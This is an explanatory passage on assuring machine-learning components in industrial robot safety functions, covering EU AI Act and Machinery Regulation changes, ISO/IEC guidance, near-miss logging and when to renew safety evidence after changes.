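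*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempts machinery from most of the EU AI Act, which would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines. The regulation came into force on 27 July and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For up to 18 months after January 2027, a learned safety function may therefore have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganize the obligations rather than eliminate them, and that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

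The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps decide which AI systems count as high-risk. A system that only automates work or improves performance doesn't fulfil a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, and that could easily include a learned controller for a strong robot arm. If the robot has an independent protective stop, the manufacturer has a good argument that the controller isn't a safety component.

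International guidance on learned safety functions is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers methods but doesn't set requirements. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same three uses. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will include details on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed in April 2026. Germany has an application rule for autonomous systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, which applies to machinery according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation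 Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022).

### Watching the cell after approval

A safety case describes the cell on the day of approval, but both the people and the robot will change later. *ACCESS* argues that some assurance work for robots has to move from development to run time. In the example cell, this mostly means keeping a useful log.

Each time a person enters, the log should record where the scanner first detected them, how fast they approached, how fast the arm was moving, and how large the gap was when the arm stopped. An entry counts as a near miss if the gap was smaller than the calculation predicts, even if the worker didn't notice. The scanner can't log the people it misses, so the company needs a separate camera to check it. The camera doesn't have to meet a performance level, because it has no part in stopping the arm.

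One person approaching at 2.1 metres per second refutes the claim that nobody exceeds 1.6. With a total reaction and stopping time of 0.4 seconds, the extra speed reduces the margin by only 0.2 metres, so the cell may be able to keep running while someone finds out why the person was hurrying. If the safety case instead assumes that 1 entry in 1,000 is too fast, the team has to count the fast entries. If that rate were correct, three or more in 500 would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so seeing that many is a good reason to reassess.

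The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires machines to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions, and the company must keep that data for a year. Both records are meant to demonstrate compliance to the authorities, so logging near misses is largely the company's own responsibility. Managers should be careful about using a near-miss log to punish people, since workers who expect a reprimand have a reason to find a way in that the scanner doesn't cover.

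After a change, the team can go through the claims one by one and ask which evidence still applies:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retrained controller, same speed cap and load | Recordings of how people react, simulated search, and stopping tests unless they covered the worst motion |
| Retrained network that triggers the stop | All evidence on detecting people and on processing time |
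| Moved table, fence or pallet stack | Scanner coverage, distances, blind corners and restart logic |
| Heavier gripper or workpiece | Stopping tests |
| New shift, temporary staff or different job | Human model, speed bound and test population |

If a claim loses its evidence, the safety case no longer holds, and the cell should stop or go back to the last approved version until the team replaces the evidence. Going back is easy for software if someone has kept the old version, but much harder for a layout.

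The legal threshold is higher. The Regulation counts a change as a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls (or new measures for stability or strength). A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. A retrained controller that moves the robot closer to people might increase the risk without requiring a new guard, and so not meet this definition. A company that reassessed the cell only after substantial modifications would miss many changes that undermine its evidence.

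### Should a learned component be part of the safety function?

Safety engineers disagree about whether the safety function should include learned components, and the ISO/IEC report covers both arrangements. Those who want to keep learned components out can point to the example cell, where the scanner and stop are simple enough to verify and most of the safety argument still holds after the company retrains the controller. If the safety function included a learned detector, every retraining would put the argument's central claim in doubt.

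Supporters of learned safety functions argue that conventional sensors are crude. A low scanner can't tell a worker from a pallet truck or detect an outstretched arm. A camera that reliably did both could let the robot work much closer to people and could also detect someone climbing the back fence. The Machinery Regulation already provides a certification route for safety functions that use machine learning, but a notified body can only judge the evidence it gets, and the route doesn't make rare behaviour any easier to test.

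A compromise is to let the network trigger additional stops but never cancel one from the scanner. If the network misses the climber, the climber is no worse off than with the scanner alone, unless workers have started to rely on the network. This is a sensible first step for many cells, but it doesn't recover any production. To do that, the network would have to override the scanner and keep the arm moving, and a missed detection could then injure someone.

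For the example cell, keeping the network outside the safety function is the better choice for now, because a scanner can do the job. The choice is harder for a humanoid that has to recognize a crouching worker before it decides whether to sit down. If no conventional sensor can do this, the company has to rely on a learned component or keep people away from the robot. A company that chooses the learned component should probably start with a light, slow robot that can't fall on anyone, so that a person the network misses is unlikely to be seriously injured while the company learns how often the network fails.
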